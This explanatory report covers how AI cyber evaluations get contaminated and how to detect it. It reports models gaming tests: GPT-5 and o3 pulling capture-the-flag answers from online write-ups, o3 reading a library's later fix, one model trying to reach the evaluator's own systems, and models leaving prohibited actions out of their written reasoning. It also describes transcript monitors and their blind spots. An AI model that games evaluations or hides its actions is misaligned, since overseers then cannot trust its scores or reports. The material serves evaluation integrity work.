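# Undisclosed software vulnerabilities in AI evaluations: keeping tests uncontaminated, reporting flaws and getting them fixed

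## How a software vulnerability becomes public and how a model comes to know of it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as read another person's files or take over a computer. AI developers, government institutes and specialist testing companies measure how well AI models find, exploit and repair such flaws. Many of their tests reuse old vulnerabilities, which are plentiful. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) drew on a database that held 418,263 entries from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in November 2026. An old vulnerability usually has a published answer, which a model may have read in training or may look up during the test, so evaluators increasingly use undisclosed vulnerabilities, which nobody has described in public. Reporting and repairing such a flaw would make the people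 who run the affected software safer, but the repair and the write-up then become public text that later models learn from.

### One invented bug, from discovery to public exploit

Suppose that hundreds of photo programs and websites open picture files with Larkpic, an invented open-source library. Every picture file contains a caption and a number giving the caption's length. Larkpic sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the caption, then copies in the stated number of characters without checking that they fit. A caption that is too long overwrites whatever the program keeps in the neighbouring memory. Under the definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the missing check is a vulnerability because an attacker could use it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The definition excludes mistakes that have no effect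 on security.

A researcher notices the missing check and makes a picture whose caption crashes Larkpic. Such a file is a proof of concept, which shows that the vulnerability is real but need not do harm. An exploit uses the flaw, for instance through a picture that makes the viewer's computer run the attacker's commands. Getting from a proof of concept to an exploit can take a lot of work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account by the AI company Anthropic of tests on one of its models, describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that crashes the program. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

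On the day it is discovered, the Larkpic flaw is a zero-day, meaning that neither the public nor the maintainers (the people who look after the code) know of it, so no fix exists. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw in hardware, firmware or software. After disclosure the flaw becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure. A fix usually exists by then, though many users have yet to install it. "Undisclosed" flaws include both zero-days and flaws that maintainers already know of and are privately fixing.

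The researcher chooses coordinated disclosure, which means she reports the flaw privately, allows time for a fix, and only then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled such cases since 1988, divides the process in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The case is under embargo until the agreed publication date, and everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. For Larkpic, the process might run as follows. The dates and the identifier are invented, and the CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900 for such invented identifiers.

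| Date | Event | What the public can now read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The researcher finds the flaw and makes a proof of concept | Nothing |
| 9 March | She reports it privately and the embargo begins | Nothing |
| 20 April | The maintainers add the missing check to the code (the fix commit) | The changed lines, under the message "tidy caption handling" |
| 4 May | They release a repaired version | The new version and its release notes |
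| 11 May | They publish an advisory | What the flaw is, which versions have it, which version removes it |
| 12 May | The entry CVE-1900-0001 appears in the catalogue | An identifier, the type of flaw, a link to the advisory |
| 25 May | A security company posts its own analysis | A step-by-step explanation of the flaw |
| 30 June | A stranger posts exploit code | A working attack |

Public text about the flaw first appears on 20 April, three weeks before anyone announces a vulnerability. Larkpic's developers work in the open, so anyone can read the fix commit as soon as it lands. Its bland message is normal practice, which *Fixseeker* (2025), a study of such "silent" fixes, attributes to disclosure guidelines that advise developers not to mention security when they describe the change. But the changed lines still show where the check was missing. Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap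 to the bug", and the model they tested, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote exploits for old Linux flaws when given only a CVE identifier and a pointer to the fix commit.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) dated each step for 593 vulnerabilities in Java libraries. In 553 cases, or 93%, the fix commit came before the entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government service that publishes its own record for each CVE. For 261 of the vulnerabilities, the maintainers had linked the fix to a public report, such as a discussion in the project's issue tracker. In 242 of those, a readable description of the problem was online before both the fix and the database entry. These figures cover only open-source Java libraries. Closed-source software has no public commit, and the first trace is often the finished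 update. Disclosure can also trail the fix by far longer than Larkpic's three weeks. The median lag was 599 days in one group of cases in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), although that study deals with unusually slow cases.

A vulnerability's entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue comes late partly by design. The CVE Program authorises organisations, often the software's makers, to issue identifiers. Once such an organisation has made an identifier public, it must publish the entry within 72 hours. The entry must link to another public notice of the flaw, published earlier or at the same time. An evaluator who dates a vulnerability by its CVE entry is therefore using one of the later dates available.

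Most vulnerabilities never get public exploit code, and when they do, the delay varies widely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study by Householder and colleagues, who found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 catalogued vulnerabilities, with a median delay of two days and a mean of 91. Among vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated public exploits for 36%, with a median delay of 610 days after disclosure. The two medians are not directly comparable, because the populations differ and the later study uses the date when somebody recorded an exploit, which can fall well after its first appearance. Long delays matter for testing because the training data of a model trained one year after disclosure may include only a description of the flaw, while its successor's may include a complete attack.

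### Two routes into a model

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text and code, much of it from the public web. Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Training contamination is the presence of a test's material or solution in that data. It artificially inflates scores, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A model with a cutoff of 30 April could have learned from the Larkpic fix commit, even though nobody had yet called the change a security fix. An evaluator who compared the cutoff only with the CVE entry of 12 May would wrongly think the test was uncontaminated. A model can't necessarily recall everything in its training data. One quiet commit among billions of lines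 of code may leave no usable trace, and a model is more likely to recall a flaw that fifty blogs have explained. Carlini and colleagues saw recall in a few cases, when their model referred to published walkthroughs of Linux flaws.

A model can also gain access to information about a vulnerability during the test. Evaluators often run a model as an agent that can run commands, read files and, if they allow it, open web pages. Solution contamination occurs when the model has access, during the test, to information about the solution that it was not meant to have. This definition follows the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, which distinguishes the problem from training contamination because it can arise even when the test material is newer than the model. The training data of an agent with a January cutoff doesn't cover Larkpic's missing check, but in June the agent can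 find the security company's analysis with one search. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists searching the internet for solutions among the common shortcuts in the institute's own cyber tests. Even without internet access, an agent may have the fix commit in its files if the evaluator supplies Larkpic's code with its full change history.

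Evaluators need one precaution against what a model learned in training, such as choosing a vulnerability newer than the training cutoff, and another against search, such as cutting the internet connection.

Whether a text contaminates a test also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Real attackers read advisories, so an evaluator measuring how well a model turns a disclosed flaw into an exploit can give the model the Larkpic advisory. The same advisory would contaminate a test of whether the model can discover the flaw. The testing company Irregular distinguishes between these two kinds of test in *FrontierCyber*, its June 2026 benchmark, and notes that a discovery task becomes an N-day task once someone discloses the flaw.

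### Why prior knowledge misleads

AI companies use cyber evaluations to help decide when to add safeguards or hold back a release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, each of its member companies has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and these frameworks typically set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must take one of these steps. Developers often test a model before they apply safeguards, to see its full ability, and again afterwards, to see how much of that ability the safeguards block. Benchmarks give many models the same tasks so that their results can be compared. Governments also want such measurements. US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

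Several of the thresholds concern flaws that nobody has found. The Forum reports that nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. As of January 2026, one of Meta's thresholds described a model that finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. Remembering the solution to an old flaw is poor evidence that a model can find and exploit new ones.

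A small calculation shows the size of the possible error. Let a test contain *n* old vulnerabilities, of which the model remembers the solutions to *m*, and let it solve the remainder by its own work at a rate *p*. If memory never fails, the score is

(*m* + (*n* − *m*) × *p*) / *n*.

Suppose a model remembers the solutions to 60 of 100 tasks and can solve half of the rest. It scores 80%, although it would solve only about 50% of comparable flaws that it had never met. A newer model with the same skill and a later training cutoff might remember 80 solutions and score 90%, which its developer would mistake for progress. Live search also distorts comparisons, because a model that fetches the answer outscores one that does the work. NIST points out that the ranking then in effect penalises models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions. Hamin and Edelman argue in *Cheating On AI Agent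 Evaluations* that a score is less useful for real-world decisions if a model can raise it without improving at the skill.

Tests on known flaws still have value. Irregular acknowledges that they can require real work, since the model may have to build the software, reach the faulty code and adapt an exploit to its surroundings. But success then mixes reasoning with recall, and the score does not separate them. N-days also matter because, as Carlini and colleagues note, they cause a large share of real-world harm. To test what a model can discover, however, Carlini's team used zero-days, reasoning that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew of.

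### Secrecy and repair

Suppose the person who found the Larkpic flaw on 2 March works for an evaluator. As long as she keeps it secret, she can test every new model on it, knowing that no public page contains the answer. Once the maintainers publish the fix, the flaw starts to lose its value as a test of discovery. But Larkpic's users cannot protect themselves by updating until a fix exists, and the evaluator's silence does not stop anyone else from finding the same missing check.

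In a study cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as a factor of 100,000. These findings explain why coordinated disclosure puts the fix before the announcement. Keeping a flaw secret leaves users exposed to attackers who already know about it, while announcing it without a fix alerts other attackers. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers when the people running the software have no remedy.

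An evaluator can find undisclosed vulnerabilities without looking for them. Irregular was making its test suite more like real systems when the suite began to turn up real bugs. Three were zero-days, in the code-hosting program Soft Serve and the JavaScript engine QuickJS. The company says in *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* that all three are now disclosed and patched.

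The evaluator therefore has duties to three groups. People who rely on the score to decide on a release or a safeguard need a test whose answer no model has seen, but they also need enough detail to believe the result, and that is hard to give while the test is secret. The software's users need the flaw fixed, and they need to hear about it in time to act, even when a fix is ready. In the Java study by Hasan and colleagues, 1,430 of the 1,677 updates that they could date came after the vulnerability had appeared in the national database. Maintainers need an accurate report and time to work on it before the flaw becomes public. That can mean keeping it quiet for longer than users would choose, which is why disclosure policies set deadlines. Maintainers also need reports to arrive at a rate they can handle. Anthropic had professional reviewers check the most severe findings of Claude Mythos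 Preview before sending them on, to avoid flooding the projects, and in April 2026 maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

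## Checking whether a model already knew or looked up the answer

Many cyber benchmarks consist of flaws that are already public, so an evaluator who uses one has to estimate how much of a score came from prior knowledge. To check whether the model remembers a flaw, evaluators compare scores on older and newer flaws, ask the model about the flaw without giving it the code, and read the transcript for references to published work. (A transcript records the model's visible reasoning, its commands and their output during a run.) To check for solution contamination, they search the transcript for any point where the agent fetched an answer. These checks can reveal prior knowledge but cannot rule it out.

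### Comparing scores before and after the knowledge cutoff

If a model does much better on flaws published before its knowledge cutoff than on equally hard flaws published afterwards, memory is a likely reason. In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using a benchmark of 200 catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They randomly selected 15 vulnerabilities from before the cutoff and 15 from after it, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o (cutoff September 2023) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (August 2023). Both models were already old, so more of the flaws had been published after their cutoffs. The two tasks were writing a fix and writing a proof of concept.

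| Task and model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fix, GPT-4o | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
| Fix, Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| Proof of concept, GPT-4o | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0 of 15 |
| Proof of concept, Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Neither model did consistently better on the older flaws. Lee and colleagues concluded that the two groups did not differ significantly, since chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed about a quarter of the time (p = 0.27).

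That is weak evidence against memory, because no difference in the table is larger than a single task. Suppose a model's true success rate is *p* on both sides of the cutoff, with *n* tasks on each side. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

√(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a success rate of 30% and 15 tasks in each group, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 15) = 0.167, or about 17 percentage points. By the usual 5% standard, a gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as more than chance, so a gap under about 33 points doesn't establish whether there is a real difference.

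If a model has memorized a share *r* of the old solutions and solves everything else at rate *p*, its score on the old flaws exceeds its score on the new ones by *r* × (1 − *p*). A model that has memorized one old solution in five and solves 30% of the rest gains 14 points, which a comparison of 15 old and 15 new flaws would usually fail to detect. To gain 33 points, it would need to have memorized nearly half of the old solutions, and even then about half of such experiments would fall short of statistical significance. Reducing the gap needed for significance from 33 points to 10 takes roughly 160 tasks of each kind.

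Two larger studies used the same method. *CyberGym* (2025) asked agents to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from short descriptions. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) gave an agent the fixes for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked it to write a proof of concept for each.

| Study and model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | 0.87 |
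| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | 0.13 |
| CyberGym, GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | 0.86 |
| CyberGym, o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | 0.77 |
| Patch-to-PoC, stronger of two settings | 58.6% of 58 | 52.4% of 42 | 0.55 |

None of these gaps is statistically significant, but with only 88 newer tasks, the estimates are imprecise. The margin of error on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap is about 7 percentage points either way, and its whole score was only about 12%, so memory could still account for half of it. GPT-4.1 did worse on newer flaws, as a model that remembered some older ones would, but a gap that large would occur by chance in about one comparison in eight. *CyberGym* also argues that reproducing a flaw takes complex reasoning that nobody has published. That argument is weaker for the Linux flaws in *Patch-to-PoC*, because many of them have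 public write-ups and exploit code.

A score gap between older and newer flaws can also appear, or disappear, because one group is harder. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the agent reproduced 64.5% of ordinary flaws but only 29.2% of race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations. If the newer group had contained many more race conditions, its lower score could have looked like evidence that the model remembered the older flaws. *Patch-to-PoC* therefore checked the mix before comparing scores, and found that race conditions made up 24.1% of the older group and 23.8% of the newer one. In *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in Java code, the four strongest commercial models scored higher on the newer flaws, probably because the older ones were harder. Such a difference in difficulty could hide any advantage the models gained from remembering the older flaws.

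The choice of date also affects the comparison. Lee and colleagues sorted flaws by the day an organisation reserved the CVE identifier, *CyberGym* by disclosure date and *Patch-to-PoC* by the date of the fix commit. As with Larkpic, a late date can make a flaw count as new even though its fix commit could have been in the model's training data. Each misplaced flaw makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the gap that memory would cause. The comparison also has to run offline, as it did in *Patch-to-PoC*, because an agent with a search engine can find write-ups of flaws from both groups.

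As newer models are trained on later data, a benchmark eventually has no flaws published after their cutoffs. *CyberGym* appeared in June 2025, so its original tasks provide no "after" group for a model with a later cutoff. Some evaluators keep adding recent flaws to their benchmarks for this reason. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) used 40 CVEs, but only three distinct CVEs were published after the cutoff of a model being tested, so the researchers chose not to report a before-and-after rate. They could not find an official cutoff for one model, Kimi K2.5.

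### Asking for the answer without the code

A more direct check is to withhold the material a model would need to solve the task and ask for the answer anyway. This works well with capture-the-flag challenges, exercises borrowed from hacking contests in which the contestant breaks into a system or analyses a file to find a secret string called the flag. *Reveree* (2026) asked models for the flags of reverse-engineering challenges, which normally involve working out what a compiled program does, but supplied only the challenge descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a contest for students, and for almost none from the harder NYU-CTF set. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the correct answers, because when CAISI reviewed its runs on Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag challenges, it found that every model had tried to guess flags and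 no guess had ever succeeded.

So the model has memorized some picoCTF flags. Memorized flags probably account for only a small part of the scores, because agents with access to the programs solved at least 85% of the picoCTF challenges. However, a model could remember how to solve a challenge without remembering its flag.

For other tasks a correct answer is harder to interpret, because a good description lets a knowledgeable reader guess where the fault lies. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) dealt with this by varying the description. The benchmark covers bugs in software that runs across several computers, with no special focus on security. It gave GPT-5.4 reports of 66 bugs, without code, tools or internet access, and asked it to name the faulty files and functions. The model identified 43.9% of the files and 17.1% of the functions from the original reports, 42.7% and 21.1% from reports with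 the identifying details removed, and none from the bug's tracking number alone. In a separate test, it failed in all 360 attempts to name the tracking number that belonged to a report. The model was apparently inferring likely locations from the symptoms rather than remembering the bugs. It did better when it could read the code.

The cue can also contain too little information to reveal what a model remembers. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that weed out false alarms from vulnerability scanners, gave three models only the name of a test file, such as BenchmarkTest00171, and asked whether the file contained a vulnerability. The models were right 51.6%, 51.0% and 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. They had evidently not memorised a list of file names and answers. But the result does not show whether they would recognise the code itself, which contains thousands of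 cues more distinctive than a five-digit number. A model that does not recognise the name "Larkpic caption flaw" might still complete the missing check correctly when shown the surrounding lines.

An evaluator therefore learns more from a correct answer in a recall test than from a wrong one, and learns nothing about the model's memory from a refusal.

### Reading transcripts for signs of memory

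Sometimes a model refers openly to what it has read, as Claude Mythos Preview did with published walkthroughs of Linux kernel flaws. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues name CVE-2024-1086 as one of the few cases where this happened. The footnote shows that the model knew of the walkthroughs, but not how much its exploits depended on them. Carlini's team treated the model's results on known flaws as supplementary evidence.

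Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, describes a similar discovery at the security company Endor Labs. Several new models and coding agents, Claude Opus 4.8 in particular, at first scored well on the company's benchmark. A closer review found that solutions left in the agent's working files and recall of the maintainers' fixes had inflated some of the scores.

A mention of a known flaw in a transcript is a reason to look closer, because the agent may have looked the flaw up, remembered it, or mentioned it without using it. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests agents on finding vulnerabilities in Android apps, recorded 124 runs with a working exploit. Public vulnerability identifiers appeared in six of the transcripts. In three of these, the agent had fetched the advisory during the run. In a fourth, the identifier was CVE-2023-49105, a flaw in the ownCloud app, and the agent had fetched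 no advisory, so it probably remembered the flaw. In the other two, both from runs on an app called wallabag, the identifiers were for old flaws unrelated to the agent's exploits.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,435 capture-the-flag attempts by six models on four benchmarks, including Cybench, and traced where each flag first appeared. In 127 cases, the flag appeared in the model's own reasoning before any command had returned it. Human reviewers judged that the model had legitimately worked out 115 of these flags and recalled nine. Of the other three, one had leaked from the material supplied for the run, one was a guess and one remained unclear. The nine recalled flags are a small share of the 1,056 recovered in the study, but the count includes only cases in which the model visibly recalled the flag itself.

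A clean transcript can't rule out memory, because a model can recall a bug without taking any action. Suppose a model has already read the Larkpic fix commit. It opens the file that handles captions, remarks that the length looks unchecked and writes a proof of concept. A capable model with no prior knowledge of the bug could produce an identical transcript. As *DistDebug-Bench* points out, a model could recall a bug without mentioning its identifier.

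Searching transcripts for admissions of prior exposure doesn't help much either. *Sifting the Noise* scanned 15,636 transcripts for phrases such as "memorized" and "I've seen this before" and found none. But tests by the UK's AISI give reason to doubt that models reliably describe where their ideas came from. The tests concern rule-breaking, not memory, but written reasoning that can omit a deliberate act can also omit the source of an idea. Models did not consistently acknowledge prohibited shortcuts when asked, and often did not mention them in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87% of its prohibited actions, because the model itself determines when to write its reasoning down. In 40% of the cases involving GPT-5.6 Sol, the reasoning contained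 no sign of the prohibited action.

### Searching the logs for lookups

Lookups are easier to catch, because an agent has to run a command to fetch a page and the log records both the command and the result. But one evaluation can produce thousands of long transcripts, which makes them hard to review. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a way to automate the review. CAISI gave each transcript to three reviewer models, along with a list of known shortcuts, examples of what to count and what to ignore, and the intended solution. Each reviewer scored its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection when the average was at least 5. People then checked the successful cases. Supplying the intended solution made the reviewers much more reliable on capture-the-flag challenges, where designers hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate discovery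 can look like a shortcut.

Across 40 Cybench tasks, this search found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did so. In one of GPT-5's cases, the model downloaded write-ups, searched them for text in the flag format and submitted the match. The logs covered models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, and CAISI found no such successes for models other than GPT-5 and o3. Hamin and Edelman give 0.3% as a lower bound on the share of Cybench logs with such a success, because the reviewers may have missed some.

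Four cases are too few to distort a Cybench score seriously. But the models are from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 succeeded more often than its predecessor o3. Later figures from other tests are higher. In *MobileCybench*, agents fetched a public advisory in 4 of the 124 successful runs (about 3%), all four on the ownCloud app. One of those four transcripts never mentioned the CVE number, so a search for CVE numbers alone would have missed it. The log search covers only what agents fetched during the run, and *MobileCybench* states that this does not rule out memory from training.

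Search access can matter far more on other benchmarks. Milner and colleagues cite *CTFusion* (2026), in which adding web search to an agent raised its capture-the-flag score from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the submitted flags came from public solutions. Human contestants also read documentation online, so some of the increase may be legitimate, but it's impossible to tell how much from the two scores alone.

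Milner and colleagues also applied a stricter test than looking for downloads. They checked whether the transcript showed the agent attacking the target before the flag appeared. It did for 62% of recovered flags on Cybench, the lowest share of any benchmark, and for up to 87% on the others. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by between 17.4% and 22.6% and changed the models' ranking. Many of the remaining flags were not looked up. Some were exposed in the files, and the agent found others through sound reasoning without an attack. The team also tried a shortcut, a keyword search of the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28.2% of the properly earned flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspect, so it is useless as a detector, since the same command can be honest analysis in one run and a way to read an exposed answer in another.

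AISI's figures from July 2026 are broader still. They cover any action in its cyber tests that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. According to The Decoder, AISI's monitoring model flagged an attempt in 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% by GPT-5.5, 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% by Claude Mythos Preview. These attempts include online searches for solutions, attacks on systems that were not the target and efforts to extract the answer from the evaluation software. The rates are not comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, which counts only successful lookups on one benchmark. AISI likewise calls its rates lower bounds. The rates don't imply that AISI's published scores are too high by the same amount, because staff read the transcripts by hand before publication and the institute knows of no shortcut that went undetected and contributed to a published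 result.

### Run conditions that prevent lookups

Evaluators can also stop a model from looking up answers, most simply by cutting its internet connection, but this can make a test unrealistically hard. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software packages, and that in cyber tests they also consulted documentation and a public database of factorised numbers. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI therefore now runs coding tests fully offline but allows package installation and a list of approved sites in cyber tests.

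Even installing a package can leak a solution. In CAISI's coding tests, o3 installed the newest version of a library and read how its developers had fixed the bug o3 was supposed to fix. An agent working on the Larkpic flaw could do the same from 4 May, when the maintainers release the repaired version, simply by comparing the old code with the new. An evaluator who permits package downloads needs to exclude the target program, or supply copies of the permitted packages that predate the fix.

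An agent can also find the fix in the code's version history. In early runs of *DistDebug-Bench*, before its researchers added a guard against leaks, agents searched for and retrieved later commits containing the fixes. CAISI also saw Claude Opus 4 read later commits in a coding test, although none was the solution. The usual remedy is to give the agent a single snapshot of the code without its history.

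Other leaks come from leftover files and the task description. CAISI found that agents had obtained a Cybench flag from a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within reach. Lee and colleagues found that some of the bug reports they planned to give agents contained the official fix, because maintainers and reporters had discussed it there. They deleted the fixes and kept the rest of the discussion, which a real engineer would also have.

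A benchmark designer can make a leaked or remembered answer useless by changing the answer for each run. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark that generates a new flag for every run. The kernel benchmark with 40 CVEs similarly requires a value that changes from run to run. A flag copied from a write-up then fails, but an agent can still use the write-up's explanation of the flaw and reuse its method.

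Technical barriers work better alongside clear rules. CAISI found that its instructions had been inconsistent. On Cybench, it had never told models that they could not look up flags or walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, which it runs in a partly private version, it had forbidden models to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. The new instructions allow models to download the source code but not to look up detailed analyses or exploit code. CAISI also recommends enforcing such rules by either discarding runs that break them or automatically marking those runs as failures. Without enforcement, a model that breaks a rule can score higher than it would have by following the rule, which makes comparisons with other models unfair.

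Evaluators still have to check that the barriers work. In one AISI test, an error had made the task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. In *MobileCybench*, by contrast, no agent succeeded by consulting public sources when it had only the compiled app and a restricted network. All four lookups of security advisories happened in runs where the agent had the source code and an unrestricted connection.

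### How VEX-Bench argues that its answers were unavailable

Some tests can't be run offline because research is part of the task. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a software project and the CVE identifier of a flaw in a library the project uses. The agents had to decide whether the flaw affected the project and, if not, why not. Security analysts look up advisories for this job, so the agents had web access too. The evaluators therefore had to show that the web did not contain the answers.

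The main argument against contamination is that the labels did not exist online before five annotators wrote them. The annotators, who had experience in software engineering and security, labeled all 75 cases themselves, spending about half an hour on each. The agents worked in isolated containers that held neither the labels nor the projects' version history.

The cases came from public pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers can discuss, so someone might have given the answer away in the discussion. Shi's team read the discussions for all 75 cases and found three that covered whether the flaw was exploitable. None of the three contained the verdict or the reason that the annotators had assigned.

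They then tested whether models had memorised the pull requests. Nineteen were older than the models' training cutoffs, written by people and long enough for a meaningful test. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to each continue the text of all 19, without web access or tools. Of the 38 responses, 31 did not match the original and six were refusals or blanks. The remaining response matched ten tokens (words or pieces of words) because the text repeated its title, which was in the prompt.

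This argument depends mainly on where the labels came from. The continuation test detects only word-for-word memory, and a model could remember the substance of a discussion without its wording. But almost none of the discussions touched on the question, so there was little relevant substance to remember. General knowledge of the CVE does not count as contamination here, because the agents were allowed to look it up.

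However, this argument holds only for a limited time, because Shi and colleagues released their data with the paper and the labels are now online. An agent with web access could find them, and a later model may have been trained on them unless its developer filtered such files out. One way to filter them is to search for a canary string, a unique marker that benchmark authors can put in their files.

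## Testing on vulnerabilities published after a model's training

An evaluator can build a test from the latest published vulnerabilities, since new ones appear all the time. If nobody mentioned a flaw publicly before a model's knowledge cutoff, the model can't have read about it in training. This is the easiest way to avoid training contamination. The advisory and the fix commit provide the correct answer, and the maintainers already know about the flaw, so the evaluator doesn't need to report it.

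*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models in this way on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. All 21 dated from January and February 2026, after the cutoff of every model in the test, so the training data did not cover these flaws, though it may have covered attacking Windows in general. The models received the faulty and repaired versions of the program and Microsoft's advisory, but no internet connection. Claude Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the system and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control.

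### Choosing the date

The only date that matters for training contamination is when text about a flaw first became public, and this is often the hardest of the flaw's dates to find. The text may have been written by a user with no interest in security.

Suppose Tidebook, an invented open-source calendar server, has a flaw that lets people read each other's appointments. In February, a user complains on the project's public issue tracker that changing one digit in a web address shows him a stranger's appointments. Nobody treats this as a security problem until April. An evaluator wants to test a model with a training cutoff of 31 March.

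| Date the evaluator goes by | When | Does the flaw pass the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| First public discussion | 12 February | No |
| CVE identifier reserved | 2 April | Yes |
| Fix commit | 9 April | Yes |
| Advisory | 23 April | Yes |

The flaw qualifies for the test under three of the four dates, although instructions for reproducing it were online almost seven weeks before the cutoff. Hasan and colleagues found that early descriptions like this are common for flaws in Java libraries.

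The reservation date can also be too early, because an organisation may reserve an identifier months before it publishes anything about the flaw. A filter on that date can then discard a usable test item, but this is less harmful than keeping a contaminated item, which can inflate the score.

The date of the fix commit is a reasonable second choice for open-source software, because a script can read it from the version history, while finding the first discussion may mean searching trackers, forums and mailing lists. Release dates are worse, because the 18 Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues also studied were public for a median of 19 days before the releases that contained them. This is less of a problem for closed-source software, since Microsoft normally posts the repaired files and the advisories on the same day.

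The model's training cutoff is also uncertain. Some developers don't publish one, and even when they do, the training data can include a small amount of later material. The date of the model version is a safer limit, though it leaves evaluators fewer flaws to choose from. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026, so a flaw that first became public after that day can't have been in its training data, whatever the official cutoff.

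### N-Day-Bench

N-Day-Bench, a benchmark from Winfunc Research, replaces its test cases every month. Its creator, who uses the name mufeedvh, describes the procedure in *N-Day-Bench*. The benchmark takes new security advisories from GitHub for projects with at least 10,000 stars, drops ambiguous ones, and copies each project's code as it stood just before the fix. One model reads the advisory and writes an answer key. The model being tested gets a hint about where the dangerous operation takes place and can run up to 24 shell commands to explore the code before it writes a report. A third model judges the report.

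The hint makes this more a test of tracing a flaw through code than of finding one unaided. Preferring popular projects is also a drawback because many people read their issue trackers, and somebody may have described the problem long before the advisory.

AI Beat (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026 the benchmark scanned 1,000 advisories and accepted 47. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 83.93, followed by GLM-5.1 (80.13), Claude Opus 4.6 (79.95) and Kimi K2.5 (77.18), with Gemini 3.1 Pro last at 68.50. These scores are now out of date. The version of GPT-5.5 that Wang's team tested is dated only ten days later.

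AI Beat called GPT-5.4's lead of about four points "meaningful but not dramatic", while warning that results on 47 cases can move a lot between runs. A short calculation suggests that the lead means very little. Treat each score as an average over the 47 cases, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the case-by-case difference between two models. The standard error of the gap is then *s* / √47, and the gap counts as more than chance only if it exceeds

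1.96 × *s* / √47.

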